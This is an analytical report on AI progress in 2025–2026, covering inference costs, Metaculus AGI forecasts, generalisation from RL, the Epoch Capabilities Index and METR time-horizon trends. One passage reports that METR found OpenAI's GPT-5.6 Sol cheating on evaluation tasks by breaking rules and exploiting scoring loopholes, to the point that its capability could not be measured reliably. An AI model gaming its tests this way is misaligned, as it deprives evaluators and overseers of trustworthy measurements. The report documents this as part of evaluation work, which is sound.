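| Earlier model with far more thinking | 8 hours | $800 | $480 | 60% |

The better model costs eight times as much per task as the earlier one, but developers could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely without making AI more expensive than people. An earlier model that needs far more thinking to complete tasks of the same length loses most of its price advantage over people. Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 resembled the second row, with some exceptions, such as the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

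In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost of the tasks in METR's chart was growing even faster than their length. On each of METR's curves of time horizon against spending, he marked the "sweet spot", where an hour's worth of human work costs least, and the point where more money stops helping much. He found moderate evidence that the hourly cost at these points was rising.

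In reply to Greenblatt, Ord said that the curves of OpenAI's models cross, so a newer model isn't always cheaper for a given task length. He added that even when a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost. Greenblatt answered, and Ord accepted, that METR drew the curves by cutting runs off early, so an agent that leaves an essential step until last would look useless at a small budget, though it might have worked differently if it had known the limit.

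Another analyst used METR's data to measure what each successful attempt cost. For tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, successes cost around 3% of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend from one model to the next. When the analyst counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months.

The analyst also explained why Ord's hourly costs were so much higher. A few expensive successes on very long tasks raise a model's average horizon. Ord's method therefore uses a budget large enough for those tasks, but divides it by the average horizon, which is shorter than the tasks themselves. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, while Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1,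 an unusually expensive model.

This evidence favours Greenblatt's view, at least for the kind of software tasks METR uses. But models may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheap for them, and the 3% excludes the cost of finding out which attempts failed. A computer can check the attempts at METR's tasks, but in an office a person might have to spend an hour checking each one. If half of them fail, the checking could easily cost more than the AI.

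If AI costs roughly 3% as much as a person, a customer could pay about 33 times as much for thinking before the costs were equal. This extra spending could lengthen time horizons beyond METR's trend and make some abilities arrive sooner, but companies can make that 33-fold increase only once.

### Why a score needs a budget

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because published scores often omit what the model spent. A pair of invented models shows the difficulty.

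| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 35% |
| $10 | 55% | 55% |
| $100 | 57% | 75% |

Model A scores higher than Model B with a budget of $1, the same with $10, and lower with $100. B's score at $100 is 25 points higher than A's at $1, but A would gain 7 of those points from the larger budget alone.

A July 2026 note from METR describes several ways to deal with this. An evaluator can compare models at the same budget, compare the budgets they need to reach the same score, or keep raising the budget until further increases barely change the score. The last method works only if scores level off. If a model keeps improving with more spending, any single score depends on the budget at which the evaluator stopped.

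METR also describes an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person given the same money. AI tends to do better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones, because people gain more from extra time. If an AI beats a person when both have $50 and loses when both have $5,000, its expenditure horizon is between those amounts. This measure includes both the benefit and the cost of longer thinking, so it is more directly relevant to Ord's concern than a time horizon is, though it can't be used once AI wins at every budget.

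### Expectations for 2027

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford the larger total. At his exchange rate, those two increases would help about as much as ten times more thinking.

He therefore expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought the boost that more compute had given AI progress since 2020 might fall by about half. He didn't expect progress to stop, and he expected companies to move some money back into pretraining. He also said a new kind of scaling might appear, as RL had.

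This makes Ord's forecast hard to test with benchmark scores alone. Fast progress in 2026 is consistent with it, and, as he pointed out, the time horizons METR measures could keep growing in 2027 if companies simply spent more on each task. He also thinks that since reasoning models arrived, benchmarks have become less representative of the abilities they don't measure.

Epoch AI gives no date for a slowdown. Its argument implies that results expensive in 2026 will cost a fifth to a tenth as much in 2027, so high launch prices shouldn't hold back adoption for long. Greenblatt's view implies that models will complete longer tasks in 2027 at about the same small fraction of the human cost. If that fraction instead rises towards 100% while horizons keep growing, Ord will have been right about the source of the gains.

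OpenAI has offered a different reason for optimism. It published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and argued that better models would bring in the money for the next increase in compute. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue allowed OpenAI to buy more compute, in which case tripling compute again wouldn't necessarily triple revenue.

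The price data from 2026 don't yet show which of these views is right. Zhu's index, which was flat for the first seven months, tracks list prices per token, while Epoch AI's thirteenfold annual fall is in the lowest price of performance that models had already achieved. A better test would give the leading models of 2026 and 2027 the same new tasks, limit spending on each to 3% of what a person would charge, and compare the length of the tasks each model can finish.

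## Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened again in 2026

Metaculus asks its users when the first "general AI system" will arrive. At the start of 2025 their median answer was July 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later it was November 2033, even though reasoning models had kept improving. By late October 2026 it had fallen to November 2030.

The table adds values from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and from copies of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The last column shows how far away the median date was at the time.

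| Date of forecast | Median | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

A copy of the Metaculus page from February 2025 shows a forecast of April 2030, though that number may already have been out of date. If it was current, the forecast lengthened by more than three years during 2025.

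Between October 2025 and October 2026, forecasts shortened across the whole range of dates. In October 2025, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before October 2028 and a quarter after June 2045. A year later, those dates were March 2028 and October 2036. Measured from the day of each forecast, the time until the early, middle and late dates had roughly halved.

Metaculus users have predicted AI progress too early before. Soon after GPT-4 came out, they expected "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In June 2026, after that date had passed, the median forecast on this question (Anthony, 2020) was June 2028. By October it was September 2027.

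### Why the expert panel's date is so much later

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median date for AGI was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Metaculus median that spring was more than 14 years earlier than either.

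The two forecasts are for different milestones. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus sets four conditions, which include general robotic ability but don't cover all of those occupations. An AI without robotic skills could therefore meet the institute's definition but not Metaculus's conditions, and an AI that met Metaculus's conditions might still fall short of the institute's definition in occupations such as law or management.

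The dates also mean different things. The institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only by some later date. The Metaculus median has no such condition, and the August 2025 forecast included a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199.

Question wording can affect forecasts even between forecasting sites. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that Metaculus and Manifold may disagree because Manifold's question asks for AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a person can. Comparing a forecast with its own earlier values is therefore safer than comparing it with another forecast.

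### The hope that disappointed people in 2025

Wiblin (2026) tried to explain the reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which he hosts. His main explanation concerns how well training generalises. People in the industry had hoped that RL on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, where results are hard to check.

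Earlier models had given people reason to expect that gains in reasoning would carry over to other tasks. When developers fine-tuned those models to follow instructions, the skill spread to almost everything users asked for. But reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and code without becoming able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this lengthened his timeline, because carry-over had been one plausible way to get very fast progress and he now ruled it out.

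Wiblin gives several other reasons for the longer forecasts. Ord's work suggested that longer thinking and more RL would soon become too expensive. Models also don't learn on the job as a new employee does, and there was little visible progress on this in 2025. AI companies do a lot of work besides software engineering, which could limit research progress even if coding took no time or money. Each further improvement may also be harder to find, in which case a company might need AI to write 90% of its code just to maintain its old pace.

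He isn't very confident in this explanation, since AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale when an older method became less productive. But disappointing benchmark scores are a worse explanation. 80,000 Hours cites a study of fairly bullish forecasters whose predictions for 2025 benchmarks were about right on average. The forecasters underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was actually $30 billion. If scores matched expectations and timelines still lengthened, people had probably changed their minds about what the scores meant.

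The revenue figure suggests that reasoning models had some use outside tests, though customers may have been paying mostly for help with code, where the new training worked best.

### Why carry-over matters more than a mathematics score

A timeline to transformative AI depends on how many kinds of work AI can do. Suppose a job involves 100 kinds of task and developers can build training for ten of them a year. Without carry-over, covering the job takes ten years. If training on each task also teaches the model four others, it takes two. Raising the mathematics score from 90% to 100% changes neither figure. (The numbers are invented, and real tasks are neither equally important nor equally hard to train.)

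People can therefore agree about future scores and still have very different timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath. But Epoch AI notes that someone could have a long timeline because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades.

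As of September 2026, generalisation from RL was still "fairly limited", according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If that continues, automating AI research may require training data for most parts of the work. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. They might have to record researchers' screens or build many RL environments, artificial settings in which models practise tasks and earn rewards.

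Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that building training environments for AI models is slow work. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for AI developers, said that it depends on scarce human experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company has to hire people who are very good at attacking them. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that much of the knowledge needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on experiments that nobody has run.

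Forethought replies that a model doesn't have to transfer its skills to new jobs if it can invent a better way of learning. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. AI already very good at AI research might design an algorithm that learns new jobs from as little data as a person needs. This is a good reason to think weak transfer needn't stop progress after AI research is automated. The argument is weaker for the period before then, and Forethought accepts that a shortage of suitable data could delay the automation of AI research.

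### What the results of 2026 show

The 2026 results vary a lot in how much they can show about carry-over.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer, tasks completed in full) | – | 20.6%, June 2026 |
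| OpenAI's internal research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the September score on FrontierMath Tier 4 after Epoch AI had corrected the problem set used for the first result. The score shows remarkable progress in mathematics, but very little about whether that progress carries over to other kinds of work, because the answers can be checked and developers train heavily on such problems.

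Even more impressive mathematical results may also carry over only weakly to other skills. The AI blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that by late November Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same post, thezvi calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's judgement, but it is consistent with weak carry-over.

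ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence because each environment requires a model to work out unfamiliar rules, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize recorded a best score of 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March, 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra also scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own method for managing the model's context, but only the lower score can be fairly compared with those of other models. The rise suggests that models have become much better at adapting to new problems. However, developers may have trained on similar puzzles, and a computer can still check whether a model has solved one.

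OSWorld 2.0 is closer to the flight-booking tasks that disappointed people in 2025, and the June result suggests that such work remained difficult. The score counts only tasks completed in full, so it can greatly understate a model's competence. With 92% reliability per step and no chance to correct mistakes, a model would finish only about 20% of 20-step tasks. A later rise in the score would also be hard to interpret, because developers now train models directly on computer use.

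OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents performed on real work inside it. Their estimated success rate doubled in seven months on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. But the rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. How easily an answer can be checked can't fully explain these differences, because code is usually easier to test than a judgement about a training run. Task difficulty and how well the model understands the company's systems probably matter too.

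The most direct test is in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design evaluations, at which they failed completely, and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at the scoring, while their performance on checkable tasks continued to grow exponentially. Two tasks are a small sample, but they were chosen because they rely on judgement, and the results are consistent.

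Wiblin's explanation holds up fairly well. Models are adapting better to unfamiliar problems and have improved broadly at research work, but they still perform far worse on tasks that depend on judgement than on mathematics. His January account was less accurate about the speed of progress in 2026, because developers found they could train many useful skills directly.

### Better models, targeted training and mood

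Within weeks of that episode, forecasts were getting shorter again. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February 2026, and both were much better at long programming tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised her forecast because of a new model. On 14 January, when the leading model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that leading model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which was already more than half of the doublings she had expected by the end of the year. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also cited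 faster progress in agentic coding as a reason for shorter timelines.

Developers were also training models specifically to act as agents. Wiblin had said in January that if Claude became good at working independently, it would be because Anthropic had trained it on such tasks, not because its skills in mathematics had carried over. Transformer reports that the number of RL environments has grown rapidly and that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. This is a good reason to shorten forecasts for automated coding, which developers can train for directly, but a weaker one for AI that can do every job, because each new kind of work may need its own training.

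Mood accounted for some of the change. Claude Code became popular over the winter holidays, and a Google engineer reported that within an hour it had built a prototype of something her colleagues had spent a year working out how to build. In a February update to its article, 80,000 Hours suggested that models might have become useful enough for many people to adopt them at once, which can feel like faster progress even if the technology is improving steadily. It thought the earlier swing towards calm and the swing back were probably both overreactions.

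The Metaculus forecasts partly fit that view. The median moved 14 months earlier between January and mid-March, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. By June, it had moved back by five months. A shift caused by better models should have lasted, so the partial reversal suggests that some of the first reaction was excitement.

The February update also corrected the January account, accepting Epoch AI's reply that Ord may have overstated how long high inference costs would last and how inefficient RL is. It added that the original article had underemphasized the long software tasks that only models trained with RL can do. If those tasks are important for AI research, RL could shorten timelines even though it uses a lot of compute and its gains transfer poorly to other tasks.

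80,000 Hours attributed the gains to many smaller improvements, including better data, more efficient RL and better tools, rather than to a new kind of scaling. It said it was still unclear whether underlying progress had sped up.

### Reasoning models or other evidence

The timing suggests that reasoning models had only a modest direct effect on these forecasts. After o1 and o3, the Metaculus median was about a year earlier than before, but still within its range since 2023. It then shifted to a later date during 2025, even as reasoning models became standard and their scores rose about as fast as bullish forecasters had expected.

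By far the largest change came between late July and late October 2026, when the median moved almost two years earlier. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath came out in that period, as did Anthropic's claims about how much AI was helping with its research. The median alone is not enough to separate their effects. The number of forecasters also grew from 1,741 in August 2025 to about 1,900, so new participants may account for some of the movement over the year.

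Forecasts outside Metaculus shortened further after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Lifland and his colleagues now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and named the report as their biggest single source of evidence. In January, Wiblin had said he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research that year. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi agreed with the direction of these changes, but thought some people were overreacting and others were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been saying for months.

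Forecasters seem to have shortened their timelines in 2026 mainly because AI became useful for programming and appeared to be speeding up AI research. Reasoning models contributed indirectly, since developers used much the same RL methods to train coding agents. But the success of reasoning models in mathematics in early 2025 alone gave little basis for predicting that forecasts would lengthen later that year or that they would be much shorter by late 2026.

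The new evidence hasn't removed the doubt about carry-over. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind its estimate may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. A forecast of automated AI research in 2027 therefore still depends on models soon acquiring research judgement, or on companies being able to do without it.

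## The measured pace of progress before and after reasoning models

Forecast timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, but test results began to improve faster during 2024 and their improvement hadn't slowed by the autumn of 2026. Reasoning models could have raised scores once, after which progress returned to its old rate, or they could have raised the rate of progress. A single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate can bring a distant one forward by many years.

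### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for comparing the best models for only one to three years before scores approach the maximum, according to Epoch AI. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks and now includes more than 50.

The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives this formula for a similar index of mathematics benchmarks:

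$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ measures how sharply success rises with ability. For example, if a question has a difficulty of 140 and an $a$ of 0.2 (both invented), a model with an ability of 130 has a 12% chance of answering it correctly, a model at 140 has 50%, and a model at 150 has 88%.

An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released in between link them because they were tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks. A computer then searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

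Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, points out that only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration it puts at 90%. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

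Three scores are enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 130.0 in June 2024. In Epoch AI's later list of record scores, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores on the index rose 12.7 points in the six months to o1. They then rose 24.3 points in just over 20 months, or about 14 points a year. The table compares Astra's score with what slower progress would have produced.

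| Progress after June 2024 | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 8 points a year throughout | 147.6 |
| The jump to o1, then 8 points a year | 156.4 |
| The jump to o1, then 14 points a year (actual) | 167 |

On these numbers, the jump added about 9 points, and the faster rate of progress that followed had added nearly 11 more by late 2026.

Comparing progress before and after GPT-5 provides another check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, are 20 points and almost 14 months apart, and o1 arrived between them. Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points more. Progress was therefore nearly as fast after the switch to reasoning models as during it.

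Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The early date may be a result of the method. If the fitted lines before and after the break have to meet, a sudden jump moves their meeting point to an earlier date. Suppose progress ran at 8 points a year, jumped by 5 points when the full o1 came out in mid-December, and continued at 15 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line closes the 5-point gap at 7 points a year, so the two lines meet about eight and a half months before the jump, around the start of April.

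The other possibility is that progress really sped up before reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored less than two points above the original GPT-4, which was released more than a year earlier. A few weeks later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training, scored five points above GPT-4 Turbo. o1-preview scored only about a point above the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score, so either explanation remains possible.

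In April 2026 Epoch AI examined the question more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data, used each to predict scores over the following six months, then added another result and repeated. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, Epoch's mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data don't establish a sharp break.

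A single trend line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no clear acceleration after reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on training for these conditions, so the faster progress elsewhere may depend partly on generous budgets or on practice with similar tasks. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

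### How far to trust the index

The pace of progress before reasoning models is much less certain than the pace after them. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change. o1's score barely differs between two editions (142.3 and 142.7), but the original GPT-4 scored 125.8 in Epoch AI's table of models to December 2025, with a confidence interval from 115 to 133, and about 122 on Globaia's chart in November 2026. The climb from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a little over 3 points a year using the first score and about 6 using the second.

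The choice of endpoints can also change the result. Globaia's chart puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, seven points above Astra's September score. Measuring from o1 to Fable 5.2 gives about 16 points a year instead of 14. Any line that ends at a record-breaking model will look somewhat steep, since the next record may take months.

Another concern is the choice of benchmarks. Benchmark builders want tests that current models fail but future models might solve, and since 2024 many new benchmarks have consisted of hard mathematics or programming, where reasoning models do especially well. *General capability*, whose full title adds that such measures have no good vertical axis, argues that models strongly influence which benchmarks exist, and applies this argument to the 2024 acceleration. It also compares the index to IQ, where ten points needn't represent the same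 amount of ability everywhere on the scale. A steeper line could therefore come partly from how the index spaces its scores.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it is measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's original paper, found in an exploratory comparison that growth in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. There was therefore little sign of a lasting acceleration in March 2025.

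Ten months later the picture had changed. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and published new doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the change came from measuring the same models again. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. In March 2026, METR then corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate.

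The individual horizon estimates in the table have wide margins of error. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are three and a half doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

The shorter periods are also more sensitive to a jump. For example, the horizon might double every seven months except for one sudden fourfold increase. If the increase falls in the middle of a two-year period with evenly spaced releases, a line fitted to those two years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. A line fitted to seven years, with the same increase after about five and a half, gives 6.0 months. A jump alone could therefore make the recent rate look almost twice as fast as it was.

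Comparing two reasoning models excludes the initial jump. GPT-5's horizon on the new suite was about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours six months later. That is one doubling every 3.4 months, much faster than the old rate. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was ten months. The central estimates and the rest of the series since 2023 favour a lasting acceleration, though no single pair of models can establish it.

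### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the task suite

To find a 50% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it succeeds. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest, so a different selection of tasks could easily have given a different horizon.

By 2026, METR was running out of suitable tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR labels horizons above that length unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, was the first with a horizon above 16 hours. Most of its curve near the 50% point depended on a handful of tasks, so one unexpected success or failure could change the estimate substantially.

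Cheating also made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating includes breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in its scoring. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and by that method Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 270 hours.

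The higher figure, 270 hours, is 24 times the lower one, 11.3 hours. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at the 131-day rate. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released almost five months earlier, and the trend would appear to have stalled. At 270 hours, the trend would appear to have sped up dramatically. Neither conclusion is safe, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, or might have cheated because it couldn't. METR itself thought Sol wasn't far above the best existing models.

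METR added longer tasks in November, but tests of whether models can do a month's work are slow and expensive to build because someone has to measure how long the work takes people. New benchmarks are easier to add to the ECI, so it is the better guide to whether progress slowed in the second half of 2026.

### What caused the faster pace

Epoch AI notes that several changes happened within a few months of each other. Developers used more RL after pretraining, models began to write chains of thought, and companies used more computing power on each answer. Timing alone therefore can't show which of these caused a change in the pace of progress.

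RL is a strong candidate for explaining much of the jump, since o1's gains were largest in the subjects it trained on. Larger thinking budgets also contributed. The ECI lists most leading models at high reasoning settings, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, and doesn't hold the cost of an answer constant. Ord's breakdown of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains suggests that longer thinking produced much of the initial improvement in mathematics. Longer thinking explains less of the later slope, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result.

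Better training data and tools could also have raised the rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes progress to logical reasoning, tool use and greater reliability, and developers can improve all three with or without RL. An agent that can run its code and read the error message will do better on many tasks even if its reasoning hasn't changed.

AI's help with AI research came too late to explain the break in 2024, and people produced most of that year's gains. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and by about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Amodei's estimates of the speedup to Anthropic's overall work were lower.

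The existing index scores allow a few rough comparisons of models with and without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 and a version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, but the confidence intervals overlap and DeepSeek released that version of V3 two months after R1. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 4.7 points more than Kimi K2. It also came out four months later, and progress at 14 points a year would account for nearly all of that gap.

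A proper comparison would give one copy of a base model ordinary post-training and another copy reasoning training, then test both at the same budgets. This would measure the jump in performance from reasoning training, but measuring RL's effect on the rate of progress requires repeating the experiment with a newer base model and the methods of its time, as in this invented example.

| Base model | Ordinary post-training | Reasoning training | Difference |
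|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 138 | 8 |
| 2026 | 144 | 160 | 16 |

In this example, reasoning models improve by 22 points between 2024 and 2026. Ordinary models would have improved by 14, so better reasoning training adds the other 8. If the gap between the two kinds of model had stayed at its initial 8 points, reasoning training would have produced a one-time jump without changing the rate of progress. AI companies could run tests that compare models this way, but they haven't published a series of them. The tests would also need to include some tasks that a computer can't score, or they would measure progress only where RL works best.

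### A possible second acceleration

METR's November report on Anthropic compares progress before and after October 2025, by which time all the company's leading models were reasoning models. Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR found that scores rose about 15 points a year before that date and 29 points a year after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi quotes the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also estimated that the overall pace of progress had doubled, but this estimate was less precise, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

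METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and thought that causes other than AI's help with research had played a large role in late 2025. Some of the evidence for the 80% share it now attributes to AI is weak. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's.

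Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried a more objective approach based on code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this increase and standard economic assumptions, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. But he assumed a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

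The doubling might also be specific to Anthropic. When METR added other companies' models, the measured acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, Globaia reports. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Epoch AI's record scores, which include every company, rose only a little faster in the year to September 2026 than in the year before.

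There is again a dispute about whether progress made a one-time jump or its trend became steeper. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above it and within the margin of error. One unusually large training run could explain that pattern. In the spring, Todd (2026) weighed this explanation against more lasting causes, such as growing revenue and more productive researchers, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

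thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step, because they continued to improve after Mythos. Other writers, whom Globaia cites, think a one-time jump still fits the data. Outsiders can't resolve this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, defended them on the grounds that the details would help others to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

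### What a steady rate means for timelines

The index kept rising at the faster rate long after o1. This suggests that, at least for checkable tasks, reasoning models did not bring a one-off gain in the sense of raising scores once and leaving the rate of progress unchanged.

It can also mean that the faster rate was temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large share of computing costs, and You and Ord made similar predictions. The steady rate through 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown, but not against one in 2027. AI's help with research may also have begun to replace the gains from RL as those ran out. In that case the index would keep rising at the same rate for a different reason, and the success of RL up to 2025 would be weak evidence about what happens next.

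Even a steady rate of progress doesn't give a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows which score corresponds to it. At 14 points a year from Astra's 167, the index would reach 200 in early 2029 and 230 in early 2031, though the choice between those scores is arbitrary. At the old rate of 8 points a year, it would reach them in late 2030 and mid-2034.

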